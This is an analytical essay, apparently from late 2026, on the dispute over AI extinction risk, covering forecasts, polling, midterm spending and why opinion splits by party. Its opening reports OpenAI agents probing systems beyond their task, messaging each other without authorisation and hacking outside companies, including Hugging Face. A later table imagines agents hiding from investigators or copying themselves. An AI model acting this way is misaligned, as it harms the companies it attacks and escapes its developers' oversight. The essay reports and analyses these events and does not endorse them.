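Better isolation would have stopped this attack without changing what the models had learned. OpenAI found that attempts to probe systems beyond the task and unauthorised messages between agents became more common during a training run that helped produce the main model involved. Training had rewarded some of the probing. OpenAI therefore concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, CyberScoop reported. Carelessness at one company does not fully explain the problem either. Futrelle notes that Anthropic's agents had hacked four other companies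 and Meta's had hacked one.

Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, combines the two readings. He told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" and that the models have become capable enough for mistakes in such tests to cause real damage. This seems to be the best account of what happened in July. A serious loss of control would probably begin with a security failure, so evidence that OpenAI was sloppy is not a good reason to worry less.

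### A story inflated for effect

In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security expert Marcus Hutchins calls OpenAI's July statement a "PR announcement first and a mea culpa second." Media researcher Johannes Klingebiel says in the same article that talk of a model "going rogue" shifts blame from the company to the model. Khlaaf agrees and adds that such talk makes the product look unstoppable.

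They have a point about the wording. A company whose software has just broken into another company's servers would normally say as little as possible about how impressive the software is.

Some people online went further and called the whole thing a stunt, which the timing makes unlikely. The developer Martin Alderson points out in *The first known runaway AI agent* that Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI did. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, adds that OpenAI failed to notice the attack for days and that law enforcement became involved. Hutchins himself accuses OpenAI of being "completely reckless", which would make little sense if the company had invented the attack.

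The outside investigation makes a hoax even less likely, but it was not fully independent. OpenAI chose the period the researchers could examine and had the right to remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. The records were so long that the researchers relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read them. They also admit that some of their decisions about the text were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. They confirmed what many of the agents in the incident did and wrote, but did not check OpenAI's safeguards or its account of how it handled the incident.

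### What a 10% chance of extinction means

Even people who agree about July can draw very different conclusions about extinction. An insurer can estimate that 1% of the houses in a valley will flood next year by looking at how many flooded in earlier years, but there are no such records for civilisations that built superintelligence. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade describes his own confidence, and someone with the same information can reasonably have a different number.

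Such judgements can still be good or bad. A weather forecaster's judgement is sound if it rains on about ten of every hundred days when she gives a 10% chance of rain. No one can check Hubinger's forecast of extinction this way, because it concerns one event.

The period an estimate covers matters as much as the percentage. If the risk is the same every year, Hubinger's minimum of 10% over ten years is about 1% a year. Hinton's 10 to 20% "over a few decades", taken as thirty years, is between 0.35% and 0.74% a year. Hubinger's minimum is therefore a higher annual risk than the top of Hinton's range, even though 10% looks lower than 20%.

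Kantrowitz of Big Technology dismisses such figures as guesswork and calls the risk "completely unquantifiable". Ian Bremmer's GZERO Media finds the extinction story vague. It notes that Coxon, when asked how AI would end humanity, suggested a new virus or a hacking spree against infrastructure. GZERO calls these "crisis risks" that could kill people without ending civilisation.

Worried researchers often reply that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves will beat him. The analogy holds if AI will outmatch humans as the champion outmatches the beginner, but sceptics doubt that it will.

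A better reply to Kantrowitz is that people have to act on some estimate, whether or not they write it down. Suppose a safety measure would halve the chance of a disaster, and the disaster would cost a thousand times as much as the measure. If p is the chance of disaster without the measure, it is worth taking when

½ × p × 1,000 > 1

which means when p is above 0.2%. A government that rejects the measure is acting as if the risk is lower than that, even if it says that nobody can know. Kantrowitz comes close to conceding this when he writes that it would be unwise to discount the fears completely.

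However, this kind of calculation can justify almost any policy. If extinction counts as a loss a billion times larger than the harm done by a policy, even a tiny probability of extinction makes the policy look worthwhile. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should not restrict people's freedom based on such estimates, because no past record or accepted theory supports them. That is a good reason not to base a law on Hubinger's figure alone, but a weaker objection to precautions that impose little burden, which make sense across a wide range of estimates.

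### Why more discussion did not bring experts together

A long conversation should reduce disagreement about extinction risk if people disagree mostly because they have not heard each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt at such a conversation. The institute, which studies how well people predict events, published the full findings in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

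In April and May 2023, eleven AI experts worried about the technology and eleven sceptics read and discussed each other's arguments. The sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting things like elections and wars. Together, the two groups looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about how much risk AI poses by 2100.

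The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from about 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from about 0.1% to 0.12%. In the safety measure example, the worried group would still take the measure and the sceptics would still refuse it.

One of the best questions they found was whether independent testers would discover, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close the gap by only about one percentage point out of roughly twenty. The July incident would not quite settle the question, because the agents acquired resources but OpenAI and METR do not describe them as permanently escaping OpenAI's control.

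The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the distant future. Asked about the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, compared with 40% among the worried. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) picked out this result as especially thought-provoking. The result suggests that much of the disagreement is about how fast AI will change the world, because slow change leaves people time to notice and correct mistakes.

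Twenty-two people is a small group, and the institute chose them because they disagreed. But other research also suggests that the two sides have similar goals and differ in what they expect to happen. *Why They Disagree* (2025) compares podcast interviews with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who thinks the risk is close to zero, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts it at 99%. They mainly disagree about whether people can keep AI controllable as it develops, and whether the usual practice of fixing failures after they happen would work for a mistake that nobody could undo.

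*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, 78% of whom agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the term for Bostrom's point that almost any aim gives a machine reason to gather resources. The experts who knew least about safety research were the least worried. Reading that research might make experts worry more, but those who already worry are also more likely to read it.

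Most experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the great majority of forecasts from a large panel predicted much slower progress than those leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence implied. In a later round, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to outperform top professionals at every mainly non-physical job by 2050, assuming such AI arrives this century.

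These experts may be too cautious. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. If Alpoge's proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, stands, AI did this about fourteen years before the panel's date. That would be a reason to distrust the panel's dates, but its forecasts about mathematics don't show whether it also underestimates the danger.

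### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor defend a position between the hoax claim and the demand for a ban in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades to do it. They don't use "normal" to mean harmless or unimportant.

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the difference between what a model can do and what people use it for. Factory owners had electric motors long before they gained much from them, because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Similarly, a hospital that buys an AI system has to test it, change its own routines and decide who is responsible for errors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, which would give society time to learn from small failures before AI controlled anything vital.

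They also doubt that greater intelligence automatically brings power. An AI can do damage only through the systems it can reach, so people can limit its permissions, monitor it and design ways to stop it, even without solving alignment. In their view, an AI that misunderstood its instructions as badly as Bostrom's paperclip machine would fail at minor jobs long before anybody gave it an important one.

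They accept that AI will cause accidents and help criminals, and that it may concentrate power. Their remedy is resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm and recover from it. They favour compulsory incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and stronger defences against cyberattacks and disease. They oppose bans and strict limits on who may have powerful models, because enforcing such restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies and governments and leave everyone dependent on those few not failing.

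Hugging Face investigated the attack with a Chinese model that anyone can download, because the safeguards on the leading American models blocked the analysis. A strict ban on such models would have left Hugging Face worse off, which supports those who oppose a ban. Platformer objects that if equally capable models were available to everyone, they might help hackers more than defenders.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) also argues for building the capacity to respond. It compares July's events to the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's experiment that got out of control and disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. The worm led to the first emergency team for computer security, but that team began with four part-time workers, and a working international network took until about 2005. According to the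 article, we don't have that long now.

Other events of 2026 are harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The Riemann result doesn't refute them, because a mathematical proof is weak evidence of how quickly hospitals will change. Anthropic's thirteenfold growth in revenue is better evidence of fast adoption, though a company can buy AI without changing much about how it operates. The biggest problem for their view is that AI companies adopt their own inventions almost immediately. If models increasingly build their successors, slow adoption in hospitals won't delay the most dangerous step.

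The events of July also weakened Narayanan and Kapoor's assumption that organisations will be careful with systems that have not proved reliable. Newport cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI trained its models more aggressively to catch up with Anthropic, despite having received warnings of a "breakaway hacking incident". Narayanan and Kapoor are probably still right about how slowly most of the economy will change, but they were too optimistic about the companies that build the models.

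### Observations that should change minds

Few people in this debate say in advance what would prove them wrong. Each observation below should move people's views in the direction shown.

| Observation | Who should change their mind, and how |
|---|---|
| Agents attack outside systems with normal safeguards and monitoring switched on | People who blame weak test conditions should worry more |
| Companies fix the causes of July's behaviour, and several generations of more capable models stay within their limits | People who fear loss of control should worry less |
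| Agents hide from human investigators, or copy themselves to machines their developer can't reach | Nearly everyone should worry much more |
| Investigators with full access find that a company exaggerated what its models did | Everyone should trust the companies' warnings less |
| AI does research without people, and each generation arrives sooner than the last | People who expect slow change should expect faster change and worry more |
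| Models keep improving for years, but most workplaces barely change | People who expect sudden upheaval should expect it later |
| Defenders contain larger attacks quickly | Supporters of a ban should have more confidence in resilience |

Some of these tests need better access than outsiders have had. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants researchers to trace misbehaviour to the training that caused it and to judge whether the developer's remedy would reliably work. METR also wants them to check whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances.

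The early evidence on whether OpenAI's remedies work is discouraging, because the September incident and the shelving of its October model both came after the company had tightened its controls. OpenAI did catch both problems, which slightly supports the people who trust monitoring. Two months is too short to show that the problem can't be fixed, but anyone who thought in July that a better sandbox would be enough now has reason to be less sure.

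## What the public thinks and how it voted in 2026

The argument over AI risk reached most American voters in September 2026, about seven weeks before the midterm elections of 3 November. In the polls that followed, large majorities said they were worried about AI and wanted companies to meet safety standards. Voters then rejected data centres in nearly every local ballot on them. Many of those voters were probably thinking about their electricity bills, so the results may not reflect the same concerns as the polls.

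### The autumn polls

Public First, a London research firm that polls for Politico, surveyed 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The firm is separate from the American campaign network of the same name, which spent heavily on the midterms. Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją. Zostały nam cztery lata?* also reports the answers of people who saw little or no danger. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) followed on 18 September.

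The Quinnipiac University Poll in Connecticut asked the widest range of questions and published the answers in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). 최's *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차* gives the dates of the interviews, and El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists all four answers to the question about pace. As the midterms approached, the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, ran the poll described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. ABC News, the *Washington Post* and the polling company Ipsos ran a poll in October, which The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes at length.

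| Poll | Dates and sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | Risk that AI destroys humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26%, very small 15%, none 7% |
| Politico/Public First | Same | Whether to pause AI development | Pause 48%, continue 31%, don't know 22% |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Whether to slow or stop AI | Americans want to slow development but not stop it |
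| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | Concern that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival" | Very concerned 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |
| Quinnipiac | Same | Making companies meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
| Quinnipiac | Same | What American AI companies should do | "Stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" 30%, slow down for the same reason 47%, keep the current pace 14%, go faster 5% |
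| AP-NORC | As the midterms approached, US adults | Speed of AI development | "Too fast" 64%, "about right" 27%, "too slow" 8% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October, 2,545 adults | Risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | "High risk" 33% |

Polls on extinction risk differ less than their headline figures suggest. Politico's headline figure of 63% includes the 26% who saw only a moderate risk. The remaining 37% is close to the 38% who told Quinnipiac they were very concerned and the 33% who said in October that the risk was high. So somewhat more than a third of Americans seem to regard extinction as a serious danger. Another quarter to a third express some worry when pollsters ask about it.

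Quinnipiac's question is easy to agree with because "could potentially threaten" covers even a remote chance. Someone who put the odds at one in a thousand might honestly say they were somewhat concerned, so the 73% who were very or somewhat concerned don't all share Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%. Many of them probably weren't picturing a machine takeover. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

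Support for stopping AI depends on what other options a poll offers. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing and carrying on, nearly half wanted a pause. Quinnipiac also offered slowing down, and only 30% wanted to stop. The largest group chose slowing down, which is closer to Amodei's pacing than to Sanders's ban, though the question didn't mention either man.

The 86% support for safety standards is more solid, because the question included a cost. But the question left out who would write the standards and what would happen to a company that failed them, so supporters of audits and supporters of a ban could both have said yes.

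### Whether the September warnings raised the figures

Politico's interviews began the day after Amodei published his essay and ended the day after Trump's "hoax" posts. People who have just heard a frightening claim on the news are more likely to tell a pollster they are frightened, so the September figures on human survival may be unusually high. The October figure is a little lower, but the question was also different.

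Quinnipiac provides a better check because it asked the same question before and after the warnings. In March 2026, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). That was 11 points more than in April 2025. In late September the figure was 53%. Americans had become much gloomier about AI before Coxon resigned, and the warnings did not make them gloomier, at least about their daily lives. These polls don't show whether Americans became more afraid of extinction.

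The public also wanted slower development long before these warnings. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported in August 2023 that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, commissioned that poll. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reported that 76% of adults in September 2025 agreed that companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them.

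Campaign groups choose their own questions, and a demand to "prove their systems are safe" is hard to oppose. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until safety is proven, well above Politico's 48% a year later. The public had hardly become less worried in between, so the mention of proof probably raised support in the earlier poll.

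But pollsters with no such cause have found much the same. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News survey that asked voters to choose between a careful approach that managed the risks and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach, and two in ten chose rapid progress. The demand for caution therefore did not originate with September, even if September inflated the fear of extinction.

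### Where the parties agree and differ

Politico's results show almost no difference between the parties on the most extreme answer, but they do show a difference on most other answers. Some commentators saw almost no difference overall. The Politico columns below show Harris and Trump voters because Politico grouped people by how they voted in 2024.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
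| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity (Politico) | 17% | 17% |
| At least a moderate risk that it does (Politico) | 72% | 61% |
| High risk of human extinction (ABC/Post/Ipsos) | 40% | 24% |
| Pause AI development (Politico) | 58% | 44% |
| AI is developing "too fast" (AP-NORC) | About three-quarters | About half |
| The government is not doing enough to regulate AI (ABC/Post/Ipsos) | 80% | 54% |

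Democrats are more worried than Republicans on nearly every measure, and the gap is widest on regulation and the pace of development. But most Republicans think the government does too little, and Trump's voters preferred a pause to continued development by 44% to 40%. A voter who thinks the danger is a hoax would have little reason to want more government action or a pause. So either the president's position is a minority one even among his supporters, or they take the word "hoax" less literally than his opponents do.

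Supporters of the two parties agree most when pollsters ask about standards and control without mentioning a slowdown in AI development. About eight in ten adults, including most in both parties, told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that in June voters chose mandatory safety standards over every alternative, with almost no difference between the parties. The institute also found that overriding state AI laws was the least popular proposal it tested.

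Republicans care more about economic growth and about competing with China. How many Americans think competing with China on AI is important depends on the wording of the question. El Balad reports that 69% told Quinnipiac it was important, but when AP-NORC asked whether it was extremely or very important, slightly fewer than half said yes. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% also said that safety should come before staying ahead in innovation. The two Quinnipiac shares add up to 150%, so at least half of respondents must have given both answers. It is easier to put safety first and still keep up with China if China slows down too.

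The gap between the parties may have grown between June and the election. In a YouGov (2026) poll from around the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's pre-election poll the gap was roughly 25 points, mainly because far fewer Republicans gave that answer. This would fit Republicans taking their lead from Trump, but the two polls used different samples and questions, so they can't establish it. Voters had not previously seen AI as a partisan issue. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight subjects better or worse than Trump, AI regulation drew the most answers of "about the same".

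In October, two-thirds of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Among Republicans who identify with his MAGA movement, 80% approved, but other Republicans split almost evenly.

### Little trust in companies or parties

Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3% trusted them a lot. Gallup (2026) asked about businesses in general and found that 27% of people trusted them to use AI responsibly, down from 31% the year before.

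If executives warn of catastrophe to win admiration, as some claim, these results show that the warnings have not worked on the public. The results also make it unlikely that most people worry simply because Amodei and Altman told them to, since most of those who worry don't trust either man's profession. They suggest that a voluntary promise like the White House accord, which six companies signed two days after Quinnipiac finished its interviews, would not reassure many voters.

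The parties do little better. In October, 49% of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI, while 26% preferred the Democrats and 19% the Republicans. AP-NORC found that about four in ten trusted neither. In April, Fox News (2026) had reported that 51% thought Democrats would do better and 46% Republicans, leaving almost nobody undecided. A large share of voters would apparently rather not pick a party on AI, but will if they have to.

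### International rules

Americans who support safety standards do not necessarily support a treaty. The closest evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute's survey, which asked adults who should decide how advanced AI develops. They ranked international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations highest, with technology companies fourth. A person could want an international panel of scientists to advise governments and still object to Chinese inspectors in a Californian data centre. Because the institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, its results need confirmation from pollsters who do not campaign for one.

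Other countries may not share the American mood. In the poll that Sacks cited, Chinese respondents were far more positive about AI than Americans. People who are enthusiastic about AI may still want rules for it, but a Chinese government that agreed to halt development would probably have to justify the decision to a less worried public.

### Sanders, Bannon and the six factions

Some of the most energetic opponents of the AI industry are at opposite ends of American politics. On 15 September Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, headlined a forum in Washington called the Pro-Human Assembly. Sanders told the forum that a handful of the world's richest people were making nearly all the decisions about AI, with almost no public input, according to Common Dreams, a left-wing news site.

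Sanders and Bannon are more united in opposing Silicon Valley than in supporting any particular treaty. Interia reports that Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a pause with Xi Jinping, and compared such talks to those between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Bannon accepted the comparison, but he wanted to begin by cutting China off from American AI hardware, above all Nvidia's chips, and removing Chinese scientists from American research centres. China already objects to the chip restrictions, so starting with these measures would make Sanders's agreement harder to reach.

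Gage divides the people fighting over AI policy into six factions, which fit the facts better than a split between two parties. The group she calls the Tech Right is mostly investors who expect AI to bring abundance and want a single, light federal law. The AI Safety faction fears catastrophe and wants binding rules on frontier companies. AI Populists on the left think the problem is who controls the technology, and they try to make it embarrassing for politicians to take the industry's money.

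MAGA Populists, on the right, share much of that suspicion of big technology companies. Gage's remaining groups are the AI Ethics faction, which has influence but spent nothing on the elections, and the Pragmatists, who work on the text of bills. In Gage's grouping, Sanders and Bannon represent two populist factions whose main complaint is about power. The researchers who fear extinction belong to a third faction, the one that takes money from an AI company.

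### What the AI money bought

Two networks of super PACs did most of the spending. Leading the Future received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and the same from Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife. Amodei and other Anthropic staff supported Public First, which wants stricter rules. Gage reports that Anthropic itself gave $40 million to a non-profit in that network. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that the company barred the non-profit from spending Anthropic's donations on elections.

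Published totals for this spending differ widely. NDTV Profit reports that Public First put its own spending at more than $63 million and that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, for a total of at least $117 million. Gage gives $72.3 million for all AI-focused super PACs, with $27.9 million from the Tech Right and $44.4 million from the safety and populist groups. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker's figure of $79 million across 68 seats in Congress.

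Most of the difference probably comes from what each source counts. Gage's figure covers only independent expenditures reported to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which are money a group spends on its own to support or oppose a federal candidate. It excludes races for state office, such as the Florida governor's race, where Leading the Future spent over $2 million. It also excludes salaries and general advertising about AI, which a network might include in its own total. But Gage does include populist groups unconnected to Public First. Even for a single Senate candidate, Darline Graham of South Carolina, published figures for Leading the Future's support range from $3.2 million in FEC records to $4.8 million in press reports. Groups had until 3 December to file their last reports on the election.

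Much of the money went into the June Democratic primary in a Manhattan district, where Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, was running. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's donors did not gain an ally by defeating him. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's employees also protested so much over the race that Brockman withdrew a second planned donation of $25 million.

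After that, the industry's side became cautious. Sledge calculated shortly before the election that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future won with 41 of its 48 congressional candidates, against 10 of 17 for Public First, but many of the 41 were in safe seats and would have won anyway. Gage identifies three competitive general election races that the network entered, and it lost them all. The most surprising loss was Graham's, in a heavily Republican state, to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The network finished with more than $20 million unspent.

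Public First's results followed party lines. The Democrats it backed in Gage's list of general election races all won, including Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, who was behind Colorado's AI law. Most of its Republicans lost, though Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska kept his seat. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and in the closest races most Republicans backed by AI money lost, whichever network it came from. If voters had chosen mainly by AI policy, Republicans who favoured regulation should have done clearly better than those who didn't.

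The same caution applies to the AI Populists' seemingly perfect record. All six politicians targeted by the group Tomorrow Together lost, and so did all five targeted by Guardrails Alliance. Gage reports this as eleven out of eleven, but Senator Jon Husted of Ohio is on both lists, so ten people lost. Nine of them were Republicans, and it was a terrible year for the party.

The money may matter more in Congress than it did at the polls. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so opponents of regulation only have to keep 41 senators from supporting it. Even there, though, donors can't be sure that the politicians they help will side with them. Byron Donalds, the Republican whom Leading the Future helped in Florida, came out in favour of state AI laws that its funders oppose.

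### Data centres and extinction

The clearest votes on AI were on local data centre measures. Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 ballot measures in ten states, almost twenty of them in Ohio, and lost only in Harwood, North Dakota. NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted to restrict data centres, so the tallies use slightly different definitions. Some Republican candidates had anticipated this opposition and distanced themselves from Trump's support for data centres, according to iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*.

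The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that they would oppose an AI data centre in their community rose from 65% in March to 72% in September. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) puts September opposition at 85% among Democrats, 76% among independents and 55% among Republicans. The October poll also found 72% opposed overall, and opposition was somewhat stronger in the countryside than in cities.

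Most opponents of data centres have reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 72% of opponents in the March poll cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use. In the October figures, 72% of Americans oppose a local data centre and 33% see a high risk of extinction. At least 39% of Americans therefore oppose a local data centre without seeing a high risk of extinction, which is more than half of the opponents.

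Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes the opposition to data centres and the fear of extinction as two "distinct channels". Job loss is a third worry. In October 65% of respondents, including majorities of both parties, saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, nearly twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction. A truck driver who expects a self-driving lorry to replace him is assuming that AI will work well and stay under control, which is almost the opposite of what Hubinger fears.

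The exit polls don't separate these motives. In NBC's, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the question combined the two. Asking about AI directly also invites people to say that it matters. When The Argument, an American magazine, had voters list their two most important issues, only 6% included AI. A quarter of voters thought humanity could go extinct and still did not rank AI as important. This may be because people often set aside dangers they feel unable to influence, and have more immediate concerns such as rent.

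Campaigners know this. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) recommends starting with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moving on to the Hugging Face attack, and only then presenting AI itself as a threat to humans. Some politicians do mention extinction. Jon Ossoff, who won re-election to the Senate in Georgia, complained in his victory speech that technology billionaires build bunkers while warning that their own products might wipe out humanity. His complaint was at least as much about billionaires as about extinction.

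People who fear superintelligence can benefit from votes against data centers even when those votes are cast for other reasons, because a company can't train a larger model without a place to house the chips. That benefit may not last, since a developer could remove many opponents' reasons to object by generating its own power, recycling its water and paying the town generously. None of those measures would change how safe the model trained there is.

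## Why beliefs about AI risk sort into opposed camps

In March 2026, six months before Trump called the danger a hoax, his supporters were more worried about AI taking over than other voters were. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports that 52% of voters, 58% of Republicans and 61% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. By October, Republicans seemed to have become less worried than Democrats. In the poll that The Pulse of NH described, 40% of Democrats and only 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

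The two polls asked different questions, so nobody can say how large the change was. A person can fear that machines will rule over people without expecting the machines to kill everyone.

Opinions of AI in general had already begun to divide by party that spring. In an NBC News poll covered in Newsmax's *Voters Uneasy on AI, Distrust Both Parties* (2026), Democrats viewed AI negatively by 56% to 20%, while Republicans were evenly split. By April, 53% of Republicans had a favourable opinion of AI and 61% of Democrats an unfavourable one, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*. Republicans liked AI more than Democrats did, but they also seem to have worried more that it would take control.

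Researchers have several explanations for why opinions about a technical danger follow party lines. They have tested most of these explanations on climate change, crime or Covid, and hardly at all on AI.

### Disliking the remedy

People may doubt that a problem exists because they dislike what others want to do about it. The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay call this solution aversion, and they tested it on climate change in *Solution Aversion* (2014). They gave Republicans and Democrats a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, then had them evaluate a policy for dealing with the warming. Some participants read about a carbon tax or another government regulation, and others read about a free-market approach such as innovative green technology.

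Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) reports that the proposed policy affected whether Republicans believed a statement about rising temperatures, even though the statement was the same for everyone. When the remedy was regulation, 22% of them accepted that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement said, compared with 55% when it was the free market. Democrats' answers did not change.

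Another of their experiments suggests that this tendency is not limited to Republicans. Participants read about violent home break-ins, with either looser or tighter gun laws proposed as the remedy. People who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen when the proposed remedy was looser laws.

These experiments had only 120 to 188 participants each. Even if the climate experiment was the largest and half its participants were Republicans, fewer than 50 Republicans would have read each version, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 50 percentage points. Some Republicans may also have rejected the temperature figure to show what they thought of the tax, without changing their minds about the climate. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* warns that an experiment using one example of each kind of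 message can't show whether the effect holds for other messages, so researchers should expect many such results not to replicate.

Later experiments found similar effects on other topics. *Not My Pandemic* (2021), a study of 438 people, found that conservatives were more likely to dismiss the risks of Covid when the researchers emphasised government regulation. Liberals became less willing to support emergency authorisation of vaccines when the researchers emphasised market solutions, though this was a change in their view of a remedy rather than of the danger.

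*Solution spillover* (Kafka, Campbell and Kay, 2025) reports four experiments on issues that did not initially divide liberals from conservatives. The issues became divisive once the researchers paired them with a liberal or a conservative remedy. People thought the problem was more serious if they liked the remedy and less serious if they disliked it. One experiment suggests that this happens partly because people believe any gain for one party is a loss for the other.

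A larger study of a related idea found no effect. Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024), in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, tested whether people deny climate science to excuse their own selfishness. Some participants could take $20 meant for a climate charity, and about 41% did. Others could only divide the money between two charities, so they had nothing to excuse. Both groups then guessed how many of 100 climate scientists doubt that humans are the main cause of warming, and they could earn money for a correct answer. The first group should have guessed higher if they were looking for an excuse. Their average guess was slightly lower (33 compared with 36), and the difference could have been due to chance.

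The study's result, based on 4,000 participants, is a reason not to assume that people believe whatever suits them. But it doesn't refute solution aversion, because the participants had only money at stake, not their politics. Denial may be part of some people's political identity, as the University of Bonn (2024) suggested when it announced the result, and $20 would not affect that.

### A global authority as the remedy

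If solution aversion applies to AI, people who dislike international bodies should become less willing to believe in the danger when they hear that only a global authority can prevent it. People who already want to curb big technology companies should find the danger easier to believe.

Some people in the debate seem to fit this prediction. Dragu, who asks whether the warnings are an excuse for global control, writes for a publisher that opposes world government. Others don't fit. Sacks opposes global governance of AI but also fears that humans could lose control of it. Prospect wants stricter regulation but thinks extinction by AI is a myth. A defender of the theory could answer that Prospect also dislikes the remedy, because a treaty on superintelligence might push aside the laws on present harms that it wants. But the theory needs to be tested by experiment, because it can be made to fit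 almost anybody after the fact.

The March poll is a bigger difficulty. Trump, as leader of his party, had already rejected regulation the previous December by signing his order against state AI laws. Very conservative voters were still among the most worried, with 63% extremely or very concerned about AI taking control. Many of them may not have connected that fear with any particular remedy.

Conservative values may also give people one reason to fear AI and another to dislike regulating it. In a review of research on the partisan climate divide, Rode and Ditto (2021) note that conservatives tend to support the existing social order, which the consequences of climate change threaten, but also tend to prefer small government, which conflicts with the usual remedies. AI could upset the existing order too.

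*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment on whether people prefer national or international rules for AI. It predicts that people who support international cooperation will be more supportive of international rules. The experiment would show who prefers which rules, but not whether the kind of rules proposed changes anyone's belief that AI is dangerous. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on that question.

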